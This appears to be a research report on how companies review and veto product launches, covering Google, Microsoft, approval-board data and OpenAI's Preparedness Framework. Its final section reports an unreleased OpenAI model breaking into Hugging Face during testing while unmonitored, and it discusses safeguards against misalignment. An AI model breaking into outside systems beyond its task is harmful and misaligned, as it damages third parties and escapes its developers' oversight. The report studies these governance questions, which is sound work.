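The veto had some benefits, even if it also cost Google $2.7 billion. More than 500 million people were using Google Assistant every month, so adding an unreliable chatbot to it in 2020 would have exposed far more people to its mistakes than a startup could reach. Google also says it made LaMDA safer and more accurate in the meantime. Microsoft's experience suggests that Google's fears were reasonable. In February 2023 Microsoft had to put new limits on its Bing chatbot because it gave inaccurate and sometimes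 unhinged answers.

A veto stops one company from launching a product, but its wider effect depends on whether another company can launch something similar. Chatbots were easy to replace because the main ideas were public and the people who knew how to build them could resign. The credit-scoring system may also have been easy to replace, since the financial company was free to go to another supplier, though nobody has reported whether it did.

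The delay may have made Bard's review worse. Google was under so much pressure in early 2023 partly because it had fallen behind. If it had released a modest chatbot in 2021, it might have felt able to wait for its reviewers. But an earlier release could also have started the same race two years sooner, when people knew less about making chatbots safe. There is no way to test either possibility.

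### How far to trust the insiders

Insiders who talk to reporters usually want something. Zunger was unhappy with Dragonfly when he left Google, the ethics chiefs were defending their committees, and Suleyman works for a Google competitor. Anonymous sources risk less by exaggerating, but Google's threats to fire people over Dragonfly gave them a decent reason to want anonymity.

Several of the main claims have support from more than one side:

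| Claim | Who supports it | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly's managers shut reviewers out | Zunger, three anonymous colleagues, Poulson | Adkins, Sengupta, Google |
| The privacy team didn't know about the 265.com data | Anonymous Google sources | Nobody; Google wouldn't confirm or deny it |
| Google refused to release its early chatbots | Nemade, other insiders, Google | Nobody |
| Google launched Bard after reviewers found it unready | Anonymous insiders; Gennai's statement partly supports them | Gennai disputes only that the decision was hers alone |
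| Gennai edited the Bard evaluation to help it pass | One anonymous former employee | Gennai, who says she added risks |
| Google refused to build the credit-scoring system | The committee member who described the vote, a written policy | Nobody |

Google's refusal to release the chatbot is the best supported of these accounts, and it probably happened, because people with opposing interests agree that it did. People who wanted the release complained about the refusal, and they had no reason to flatter Google's reviewers. Google confirmed it when investors were asking why the company had fallen behind.

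The sources on Dragonfly are not fully independent, because they worked on the same secret project and may have compared notes before any of them met a reporter. Poulson's letter partly repeated what a reviewer had said, so it may not be a separate source, but it does show that the complaint was circulating before Zunger made it publicly. Beaumont's remark about not wanting questions depends on Zunger's memory, and Beaumont didn't respond to requests for comment.

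Gennai and her accuser agree that she changed the Bard evaluation before the senior leaders saw it. If Google still has both the reviewers' version and hers, comparing the two would easily settle the dispute by showing whether she added risks, removed them or did both.

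## What interview studies found about reviewers' power

Reporters usually hear about reviews that went badly enough for someone to contact them. Academic researchers have also studied ordinary reviews by interviewing privacy officers, engineers and AI ethics staff, nearly always anonymously. Researchers can't count overrides this way, but they can learn why a reviewer might never issue a veto.

### The privacy officers and the engineers

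In 1994 a researcher named Smith found that American companies treated privacy as an afterthought and that some ignored their own policies. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) described a new profession that was changing this. It drew on interviews with chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders, at nine companies according to Mondaq's *Minding the gap*. For a 2015 book, Bamberger and Mulligan expanded the research to more than 100 interviews in five countries. They told Solove, a professor of privacy law, that the interviewees included engineers at the same firms.

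Interview-based research concluded that privacy officers at leading American and German firms had real influence. These officers could reach the board, and they placed trained staff inside business units to raise problems while a team was still designing its product. One officer had 20 people working only on privacy and 300 more handling it within their own units.

Suppose the hypothetical team that wants users' contact lists has a colleague like this. She hears about the plan in its first week and persuades the team to discard the phone numbers of people who never signed up. The final reviewer then has no objections, and the company records another approval. If most reviews go this way, a low number of vetoes is a sign that review works.

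In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman looked for this influence among the people who build the products. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, he interviewed nearly 80 technologists, as well as 14 lawyers at outside firms. He based the article on the technologists who had worked at high-tech companies. Many of them had never heard of a privacy checklist at their company. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined, one of them for just five minutes. Several had never met a privacy specialist, and engineers often settled privacy questions by intuition.

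Google said it had a large privacy team, whose members were supposed to work alongside its designers. Former employees instead described a department that cleared products at the end and mainly wanted to know whether anyone could hack them. One remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". These accounts cover 2010 to 2016. Practice at Google evidently varied, since the reviewers on Dragonfly asked much harder questions in 2017.

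### Why the two accounts differ

Part of the explanation is whom the researchers interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan chose companies that others looked to as models, and they didn't intend the answers to describe companies in general. Chief privacy officers are also likely to think well of the programmes they run. Waldman says his sample isn't representative either. He found about a third of his interviewees through referrals, and people found that way tend to resemble each other. Some of his interviewees worked at start-ups, which may not have had a privacy officer.

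Engineers can also misjudge how much a review affected their product. If a product manager settles the privacy questions before writing the specification, the programmers who receive it may truthfully say they never met a reviewer.

But the samples overlap, since Bamberger and Mulligan also interviewed engineers and Waldman later interviewed privacy professionals. His book *Industry Unbound* (2021) draws on 125 interviews over four years, according to Paul Ohm's review in Jotwell, and on time he spent in product meetings.

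Timing explains even less. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed people between 2008 and 2012, and Waldman began in 2016. The privacy profession was growing quickly in those years, so if anything its influence should have been easier for Waldman to find.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as influence. Waldman told Solove that he had spent more than a week with the privacy team of a medium-sized technology company. The team had produced a very large number of reports, policies and assessments, nearly all of them about giving users more choice. Its "comprehensive" review of the company's products had looked only at privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. The team believed this work built trust with users, but Waldman thought it only looked like protection. On the contact-list feature, such a team might well get a clearer consent screen, but that wouldn't protect the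 people whose numbers are in somebody else's phone.

In 2018 Waldman wrote that his interviews didn't contradict Bamberger and Mulligan but suggested that the officers' vision was "not yet fully realized". By 2021 he could see no way for a company's internal programme to provide real accountability. Solove, who interviewed both sides, thinks that privacy programmes are generally good but that many of Waldman's criticisms are sound.

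Waldman says the only fair test of a programme is whether the products protect privacy. Neither side applied that test across a set of companies. Bamberger and Mulligan's best example of a result is Yahoo, which in 2004 gave the Chinese government information that led to the imprisonment of Shi Tao, a journalist. Several years later, Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency in a secret court over customers' data. Bamberger and Mulligan credit the staff and programmes the company had built up in between. They may be right, but members of Congress had also publicly humiliated Yahoo's leaders over Shi Tao's case. The example also involves refusing a government's demand rather than delaying a launch.

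The two accounts are compatible if officers at leading firms did influence policy but much of that influence was lost before it reached the engineers. Bamberger and Mulligan also found plenty of box-checking in Europe, especially in France and Spain, so they disagree with Waldman mainly about leading American companies.

Samarin, Narla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 privacy engineers in the United States and found that their duties, required skills and place in the organisation varied widely. An outsider who knows only that a company employs privacy engineers therefore knows little about whether any of them can stop a launch.

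### How a review turns into paperwork

Waldman's most concrete evidence is about privacy impact assessments, which European data protection law requires for some uses of data. A company is supposed to work out how a product might harm people before going ahead. At two companies he visited, the assessment consisted of only a small chart on engineers' desks. At one, engineers had instructions to "just check 'no'" in every box. The privacy staff and lawyers who wrote the chart told him they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy.

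An engineer on the contact-list team who followed those instructions would report no risk, and the reviewers would have no reason to look further. In this report's terms, the staff responsible for the gate had weakened it themselves, so nobody needed to bypass it. Waldman also said that every privacy professional described the assessments as a way to find risks to the company, such as investigations and lawsuits, rather than risks to consumers. A feature can be very bad for people who never signed up while posing little legal risk to the company.

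Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, explains how such forms can replace the protection they were meant to provide. He borrows the theory from Edelman's research on American workplace discrimination law. When a law is vague, companies respond by creating offices, policies and complaint procedures, and the professionals who run them interpret the law in ways that limit the employer's legal risk. Judges first mention these structures, then treat them as evidence about whether discrimination took place, and finally may accept their existence alone as proof that it didn't.

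Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way. This could plausibly happen under a consent order too, because an assessor can count completed reviews much more easily than judge their quality. But Protiviti found many gaps at Facebook despite the company's procedures, so outside assessors don't always take the paperwork at face value.

Waldman also reports that companies with a history of strong action from regulators did better at making privacy part of design. Google fits this pattern poorly. The FTC acted against it in 2011 over Buzz, its social network, yet the former employees he interviewed described a box-checking review in the following years.

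### Ethics staff without authority

Unlike privacy officers, who can point to a law, staff who work on the ethics of AI often have only the company's principles and whatever support they can find. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at well-known technology companies and did fieldwork, including at meetings of ethics staff. They call these employees "ethics owners" because they are responsible for ethics across a company, although two of the 17 were outspoken workers with no supervisory role.

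The ethics owners were still negotiating for the power to approve projects and trying to establish which executive they should report to. One said a dispute over a potential client was about "the mechanics and politics" and never really about ethics. Metcalf and colleagues worry that companies will define ethics as whatever fits into their existing procedures. Nearly everyone they interviewed had made ethics a job or a personal mission, so the study lacks the views of the product managers on the other side of these negotiations.

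*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with practitioners about which organisational structures helped or hindered their work and which they would prefer. The researchers worked for Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, so they knew the setting well. Practitioners' preferences can help in designing a review process, but they are not evidence that a different structure would have changed any particular launch.

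*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account. It draws on 25 interviews, 21 with people who worked on or studied AI ethics and four with people in other machine-learning jobs. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars, but did not watch product teams at work.

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed said that coworkers were mostly friendly. Product teams agreed that ethics mattered but often didn't act on the advice, and the ethics staff had no authority to insist. Morgan, a former ethics worker (all names are pseudonyms), said that sometimes no vice president would defend the team when it got in the way of a launch. Ali and colleagues call these employees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build their own support, one relationship at a time.

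The sample probably makes things look worse than they were, because the researchers told people they wanted to hear about barriers and challenges. But many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and some of them may have had the most serious problems to report.

Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. This figure doesn't measure the share of recommendations that were adopted, because an auditor who saw 49 out of 50 adopted would still be in the 80%.

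### Whether early influence explains the missing vetoes

Reviewers who shape a product early should seldom need to refuse it. Some of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed said that when they joined at the idea stage, their suggestions could change a product's direction. But teams often came to them after training a model, when the launch was close and there was little time to change anything. The product manager decided whether to make time, and company leaders had set the date partly to beat investors' expectations. One ethics worker, Gabriel, thought most of the anger over late objections would disappear if teams came earlier, and wondered why they hadn't.

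A director called Siva had never consulted his company's fairness team. He told the researchers that each team had its own standards, that launches went through review, and that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including the part he worked in, for racial bias in its algorithms. The fairness specialists had no contact with Siva, so their early influence can't explain why he saw so few problems.

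Early influence seems to work best when a reviewer can turn a concern into something engineers can build. Nine of the technologists Waldman interviewed explicitly equated privacy with encryption. He considers this a failure, and it is a poor understanding of privacy, but it also suggests that a concrete requirement can spread widely through a company without anyone blocking launches to enforce it.

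Other harms are harder to turn into requirements. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring whether a model treated groups fairly, engineers asked whether they needed to reach 80% or 85%, and often there was no good answer. James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that made its money from users' engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence strong enough to do that. A reviewer who must prove future harm to that standard will have trouble winning the argument, whether the review comes early or late.

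Reorganisation is a particular problem for reviewers who rely on early influence, because an informal arrangement with a product manager usually ends when one of them moves. A formal power to refuse a launch belongs to a job, so it can pass to the next person who holds it. James had three bosses in a three-month internship, and the engineers Waldman interviewed also described high turnover. If a company replaces vetoes with early advice and then reorganises every few months, its reviewers may lose their informal influence as well as their formal power.

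Reviewers who can only advise also depend on product teams' goodwill. One ethics worker, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another, Dave, found out who had the most influence on a team before deciding whom to invite to presentations of his results. These tactics sometimes worked, which is good evidence that people without a veto can change products. But ethics staff put more effort into teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on those that didn't, so the teams least inclined to worry about harm probably got the weakest review.

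The rival explanation probably accounts for some of the missing vetoes, particularly those for security problems and those at companies that put specialists inside product teams. It doesn't fit the late consultations that Ali and colleagues heard about, or the cases where engineers never met a reviewer and had to guess.

### Reviewers who avoid saying no

Few vetoes can also mean that reviewers have stopped trying. Ohm's review of Waldman's book describes an "access trap", in which privacy staff limit which objections they raise because they fear that objecting too often will get them cut out of decisions. A former Google employee suspected that the company's privacy team similarly didn't want to get in the way of creative work. "They didn't stop us from doing our work," he told Waldman. He admitted he couldn't be sure of the reviewers' motives, and they may have found nothing serious.

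Holding back can be sensible in each individual case. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer advises 20 teams a year and gets a useful change from half of them. If she refuses one launch, four teams stop inviting her, and she loses about two useful changes. She should refuse only when the harm she would prevent outweighs that loss, and in most cases she may correctly decide that it doesn't. But after a few years, the teams have noticed that she never refuses. They then have less reason to accept even her small suggestions, so she gradually loses the influence she was trying to protect.

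If teams can't launch without a reviewer's approval, they can't stop consulting her. This is a strong argument for compulsory review, and it makes the largely voluntary ethics reviews that employees described at Google in early 2023 look especially weak. Compulsory review doesn't remove all the pressure on a reviewer, because managers can still leave her out of meetings if they find her difficult, as Zunger believed they did on Dragonfly, or give her a poor performance rating.

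Trying to slow or stop a launch can put reviewers at serious personal risk. Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be "very loud" about slowing a product down. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to discover a problem just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. He said companies expected people in these jobs to tell teams to pull products, though they often weren't senior enough to make that decision.

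Several interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. If they are right, companies may not be hearing objections from the people most likely to notice certain harms.

Interviewers can ask reviewers about objections they decided not to make, which don't appear in a company's veto records. Comparing a product's first design with the version that shipped would help distinguish reviewers who influenced the design early from those who kept quiet. If the contact-list team first planned to keep everyone's phone number and dropped the idea after talking to a reviewer, the reviewer influenced the design without a veto. Meta's Privacy Review Statements, which list rejected safeguards, should contain some of this evidence, but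 they won't include safeguards that nobody dared to suggest.

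## What the numbers show about security gates and approval steps

Interviews can explain why reviewers keep quiet, but finding out whether users are safer when reviewers speak up requires counting the harm with and without a gate. The few useful counts cover security flaws and failed software updates, which companies have to fix and usually record. There is much less data on privacy harms and abuse, where victims may never learn which product hurt them.

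### Microsoft's security bulletins

Microsoft issues a security bulletin when it fixes flaws in a product it has already released. In 2004, two years after Gates's memo, Microsoft compared the number of bulletins before and after its new security work. For the database SQL Server and the email server Exchange, it counted bulletins over equal periods before and after a service pack, a release that bundles fixes. For Windows, it compared two successive server versions and counted only bulletins rated critical or important.

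| Product | Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on the market | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months each side of Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months each side of Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

Luck is an unlikely explanation for falls this large. If each of SQL Server's 16 bulletins had been equally likely to come before or after the service pack, the chance of three or fewer coming after it would be about 1%. For Exchange, the chance of one or none is about 4%. (This assumes that bulletins arrive independently, which isn't quite right, because a researcher who finds one hole often finds others nearby.)

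The 2005 paper by Lipner and Howard also used equal periods, 24 months for SQL Server and 18 for Exchange. They called it "premature" to make conclusive claims, but by the end of the paper they concluded that the SDL was effective and wrote that its benefits outweighed its costs, without giving figures for the costs. Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, gives 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61%, compared with 78% in the earlier count.

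All three comparisons are imperfect. The two Windows versions were different products. SQL Server and Exchange were older in the second period, when researchers may already have found the easy flaws. Microsoft also decided what to include in each bulletin and how severe to rate it, and it rated the Windows 2000 bulletins retrospectively because it had no formal severity ratings when that version came out. But more people were probably looking for flaws in Microsoft's software after the worms of 2001, which would make the falls more impressive. I think the improvement was real, though perhaps smaller than the falls in the table.

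### How much the final veto contributed

The Final Security Review did not cause the drop in Exchange's bulletins from seven to one. Microsoft had 21 months of results for the Exchange service pack by the spring of 2004, so it must have released the pack by about the summer of 2002. The review didn't begin until late that year.

Windows Server 2003 went through the review, which changed its default settings. But Microsoft had also trained its engineers, modelled threats, scanned the code, improved its compiler and reduced the number of features open to attack. All of this happened within about two years, and the bulletin counts don't isolate the effect of any one change.

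Microsoft's central security team ranked threat modelling as the most valuable part of the SDL. Lipner and Howard pointed out that bug counts understate its value, since a good threat model keeps developers from writing bugs. They were much less enthusiastic about testing at the end. They wrote that if testers broke into a product easily during the final review, the earlier work had failed and the team should go back to it.

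A veto can still help when nobody uses it, because a team that knows a reviewer can hold up its release has a reason to do the threat model properly. To measure that effect, Microsoft would have needed two groups of similar teams with the same training and tools, only one of which faced a blocking review. Howard told Naraine that Microsoft instead made the SDL compulsory for about 90% of the products it shipped. The exempt products were low-risk, so they make a poor comparison group.

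### Microsoft twenty years later

In 2023 Chinese government hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that give users access to their email. They broke into accounts at 22 organisations, according to TechTarget, and their targets included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyberattacks, reported on the case in April 2024. *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (Schneier, 2024) quotes the Board's findings that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Board also said that Microsoft had "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management", according to Claims Journal (2024).

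This is weak evidence about the launch gate, because a review before release examines a product's design and code and may not affect how the company protects its keys years later. But the finding shows that a company can require a security procedure for two decades and still let security become a lower priority.

Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced the following month, is a more direct test. Recall takes pictures of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for things they have seen. Security researchers who tried an early version found that it stored the text from those pictures in a database that other software on the computer could read. In June 2024, Microsoft made the feature opt-in and promised encryption and a sign-in check. A week later, the company removed Recall from the upcoming launch of the computers that the feature was meant to help sell. A rebuilt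 version reached the general public in April 2025.

Microsoft's 2012 rules put any product that continuously monitored the user in the top privacy class, so a reviewer applying them would easily have identified Recall as risky. The public record doesn't show whether reviewers approved the design, objected and were overruled, or hadn't finished when Microsoft announced it. Outsiders found a serious flaw within weeks of the announcement, and their criticism stopped the launch, which Microsoft's own process had not done.

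Microsoft was by then running a large repair programme, the Secure Future Initiative (SFI). Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists 28 objectives, of which 5 were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. In the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), 3 had reached their target, 3 were nearing completion and 12 had made significant progress. The number of objectives with at least significant progress had therefore grown from 17 to 18 in about eight months.

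Most of the other published figures measure work done. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company removed 1.4 million unused apps and that over 99% of full-time employees completed security training. The figure closest to a launch gate is that default settings now stop 83% of its software pipelines from fetching code packages from unapproved sources. This is useful because it is harder for developers to get an exception to a default setting than to get one from a human reviewer. The post doesn't report how many launches Microsoft refused, how many exceptions it granted, or how much less often attackers succeed.

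### Having a checkpoint and enforcing it

The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a regular survey of software security programmes at more than a hundred firms. Black Duck, which sells security tools, runs the survey and records which activities from a long list each firm carries out. The fifteenth edition's scorecard appears in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*. The sixteenth edition, published in January 2026, covers 111 organisations that together maintain about 91,200 applications (Black Duck, 2026).

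| Activity | 15th edition (121 firms) | 16th edition (111 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Has security checkpoints | 109 (90%) | 100 (90%) |
| Enforces them and tracks exceptions | 72 (60%) | 71 (64%) |
| Requires security sign-off before release | 69 (57%) | 62 (56%) |

A firm gets credit for the first activity even if its checkpoints are only advisory. The security group may offer an informed opinion "without trying to stop a project from moving forward", according to BSIMM text reproduced by SECURITM. For the second activity, every project must either meet the standard or go through a defined exception process.

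In the newer edition, then, at least 29 of the 100 firms with checkpoints didn't enforce them in this sense. Apparently there is a decent chance that a company's security gate is only advisory.

Enforcement may be spreading, but the rise from 60% to 64% of surveyed firms is poor evidence of it. The percentage rose because the survey had ten fewer firms, while the number enforcing their checkpoints fell by one. Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) listed enforcement among the fastest-growing activities and credited automation, which lets a firm build the check into the system that releases its software.

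The true share across the industry is probably lower. BSIMM began by interviewing firms known for good software security, and firms that volunteer for an assessment presumably care about the subject. The survey also doesn't show how many exceptions each firm grants. A firm that rejects most exception requests and one that approves every request once the form is filled in could both count as enforcing their checkpoints.

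### What outside approval costs

The best-known evidence that approval steps do more harm than good comes from DORA, a software delivery research programme now part of Google Cloud. Its 2019 report (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) draws on six years of research and data from more than 31,000 professionals.

DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) compares two ways of approving software changes. In the lighter process, a colleague on the same team reviews the code and automated tests check for errors. In the heavier one, a senior manager or an outside body, often called a change advisory board, must approve significant changes. Respondents whose organisations used the heavier process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and the researchers found no evidence that this process was associated with fewer failed changes.

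They also proposed that requiring a board's permission for every release can backfire, because teams then release less often and put more into each release. A large release is harder to test, and when it breaks, it is harder to tell which part caused the failure. DORA reports that its data supported this too.

The earlier book *Accelerate* (2018) went further and called outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Johnston, 2021, *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*). It based this claim on surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

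The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against the boards than it seems, partly because DORA's measures of performance include how quickly and how often a team releases software. A step that makes teams wait will tend to lower their score even if it works perfectly. The surveys also can't establish which came first. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after bad releases, so unreliable software may lead to boards as well as result from them. The lack of any visible reduction in failures is more serious, since the boards are meant to reduce them.

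Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has better data on one industry, finance, because it asked people about changes and also examined over a million that firms made in 2019. The firms' boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that boards might be acting more like air traffic control than quality control, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). Pinsent Masons reports that 3.8% of major changes led to incidents, compared with 1.6% of changes in general.

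A board with a high approval rate may still prevent many incidents. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and approves 920 of them, or 92%, and 35 of those cause incidents. If it picked the 80 it rejected roughly at random, it prevented about three incidents. If half of the 80 would have failed, it prevented 40, which is more than half of the incidents that would have happened without it. A board that never rejects anything is harder to defend, unless teams fix their plans before the meeting.

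The FCA also found that firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a similar split in its own research, where effective change management was associated with better availability but sending every change to a board was not. The most likely explanation is that boards waste most of their effort when they review a spelling correction the same way as a new payment system.

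### Why rare and severe harms are different

DORA counted changes that broke the software, so the hypothetical contact-list feature would count as a success if it ran smoothly, regardless of its effect on people's privacy. The surveys therefore can't show whether a privacy or trust-and-safety reviewer would have improved the feature.

DORA's recommended alternative also relies on finding mistakes quickly and reversing them. If a payment page stops loading, the team notices within minutes and restores the old version, but it can't reverse a leak of the contact lists because it can't make strangers delete their copies.

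Rare disasters barely affect the average failure rate either. A company might make 10,000 changes a year, of which 160 cause ordinary incidents and one causes a disaster that does as much damage as 1,000 of them. A gate that stops only the disaster lowers the failure rate from 1.61% to 1.60%, which no survey would detect, but it prevents 86% of the total damage.

Slow reviews of ordinary changes can still make systems less safe, because security fixes also wait in the queue. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends identifying high-risk changes early and giving them extra scrutiny, and it keeps a role for boards in decisions that trade speed against business risk. A blocking review for a small number of dangerous launches is compatible with nearly everything DORA found.

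### The figures a company would have to publish

To show whether its gate works, a company would have to publish how many launches it reviewed, how many reviewers refused, how many went ahead with an exception or an override, and how many in each group later caused serious harm. It would also need a list of all its launches, like the one the FTC proposed for Meta. An invented company's figures for one year might look like this:

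| Outcome of review | Launches | Caused serious harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |
| Approved with an exception | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Refused, then launched by override | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Launched without review | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Refused and never launched | 150 | Unknown | Unknown |

The overrides are the most informative row, because a reviewer's judgment can be checked only when the launch goes ahead despite the veto. These launches caused harm 50 times as often as the ones reviewers approved, so the reviewers were good at recognising danger. If the 150 launches that never happened were as risky as the overridden ones, the vetoes prevented about 15 serious harms, compared with 34 that occurred.

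That estimate is rough. With only 50 overrides, the true rate of harm could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, which would mean 5 to 33 harms prevented. Executives probably override the objections they find weakest, so the vetoes they left in place may have stopped worse products. The company may also watch overridden launches more closely and notice more of the harm they cause.

An experiment would be more reliable. The company could randomly give half of its moderately risky launches a full review and the other half a lighter one. If the full review cut the share of launches that cause serious harm from 1% to 0.5%, the company would need about 4,700 launches in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. At Meta's rate of about 1,800 reviews a month, the experiment would take less than six months if enough of the launches were suitable.

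Detecting the same halving for a harm that follows one launch in 10,000 would take about 940,000 launches, or more than 40 years at Meta's pace. No company could wait that long, and experimenting with the worst harms would be wrong in any case. The best available evidence for those harms would be the reviewers' record on more common harms and the near misses they caught, including what each product would have done if they had approved it.

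## Who can stop a release at a frontier AI lab

Frontier AI labs wrote their release rules for harms that no company could study by experiment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about "severe harm", by which it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Instead of waiting to count disasters, the labs test what a model can do and require stronger safeguards as it becomes more capable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with policies of this kind, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.)

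The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. For a threshold to prevent a launch, someone has to decide that the model has reached it, and someone needs the power to stop the launch.

### How a model gets through OpenAI's review

OpenAI's framework tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds: High, where a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical, where it creates a new kind of danger. A model that could attack reasonably well-defended networks from start to finish without human guidance would be High for cybersecurity.

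OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached a threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

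The framework promises outside testing only "when available and feasible". OpenAI went further in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work on site to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The four organizations can give the Safety Advisory Group better evidence, but they don't get a vote.

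If the group rates the hacking model High, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each one, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

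At OpenAI, the group's recommendation goes to the chief executive or a person they designate, who makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

After that, only the board can intervene. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee an independent oversight body, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave it authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*).

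| Who | What they do | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and outside assessors | Test the model and its safeguards | No |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the evidence and recommends | No |
| Chief executive or designee | Decides whether to launch | Yes |
| Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions, demands reports | Yes, it can delay a launch |
| Board of directors | Oversees the executives | Yes, it can reverse a decision |

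### How much power the reviewers have

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises. Under the framework, a model at the High threshold "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI releases it. But the chief executive, who also has to think about revenue and competitors, makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and can therefore overrule the group without breaking the framework's rules.

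OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decline to reappoint them, so unpopular members have little protection. Facebook's compliance officers have much more, because executives can't remove them on their own.

The group does make the final decision when it isn't clear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, a power that reviewers of older products often lacked. A team that wants to describe a new model as a minor update therefore has to convince the group. At Microsoft, the product team's own answers largely determined how much review a product got, and the same was true under Meta's 2025 automation plan.

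Secrecy should also be harder to maintain than it was on Google's Dragonfly project. Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information. Employees could therefore learn that the chief executive had rejected the group's advice. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead with major releases, but doesn't have to include the group's recommendation.

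The committee of directors is the closest thing OpenAI has to a blocking reviewer outside management, but under the framework a launch doesn't have to wait for its approval. The committee "can review decisions", so if the directors do nothing, the model goes out. They also get much of their information from the executives whose decisions they are reviewing. They can demand reports, but this helps only if they know what to ask for before the launch date.

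### Internal deployment

A release gate comes too late if the model can do damage during testing. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Microsoft's risk assessment had the same weakness.

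OpenAI's framework already covered some internal deployment, meaning use of a model inside the company before or without a public release. It applies to significant agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance on earlier ones. Its requirements depend on the type of danger. Before large-scale internal use, the hypothetical hacking model would need safeguards against misalignment (acting against its developers' intentions). A model rated High for biological weapons needs safeguards against misuse only before external release. A model rated High for speeding up AI research needs only better security against theft and tampering.

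The rule at the Critical threshold is much stricter. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model, even one it doesn't plan to release, until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. No rule in Microsoft's SDL was this strict.

But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard. A critique called *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version didn't specify how OpenAI would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had no Critical models then and expected to update the framework before it had one.

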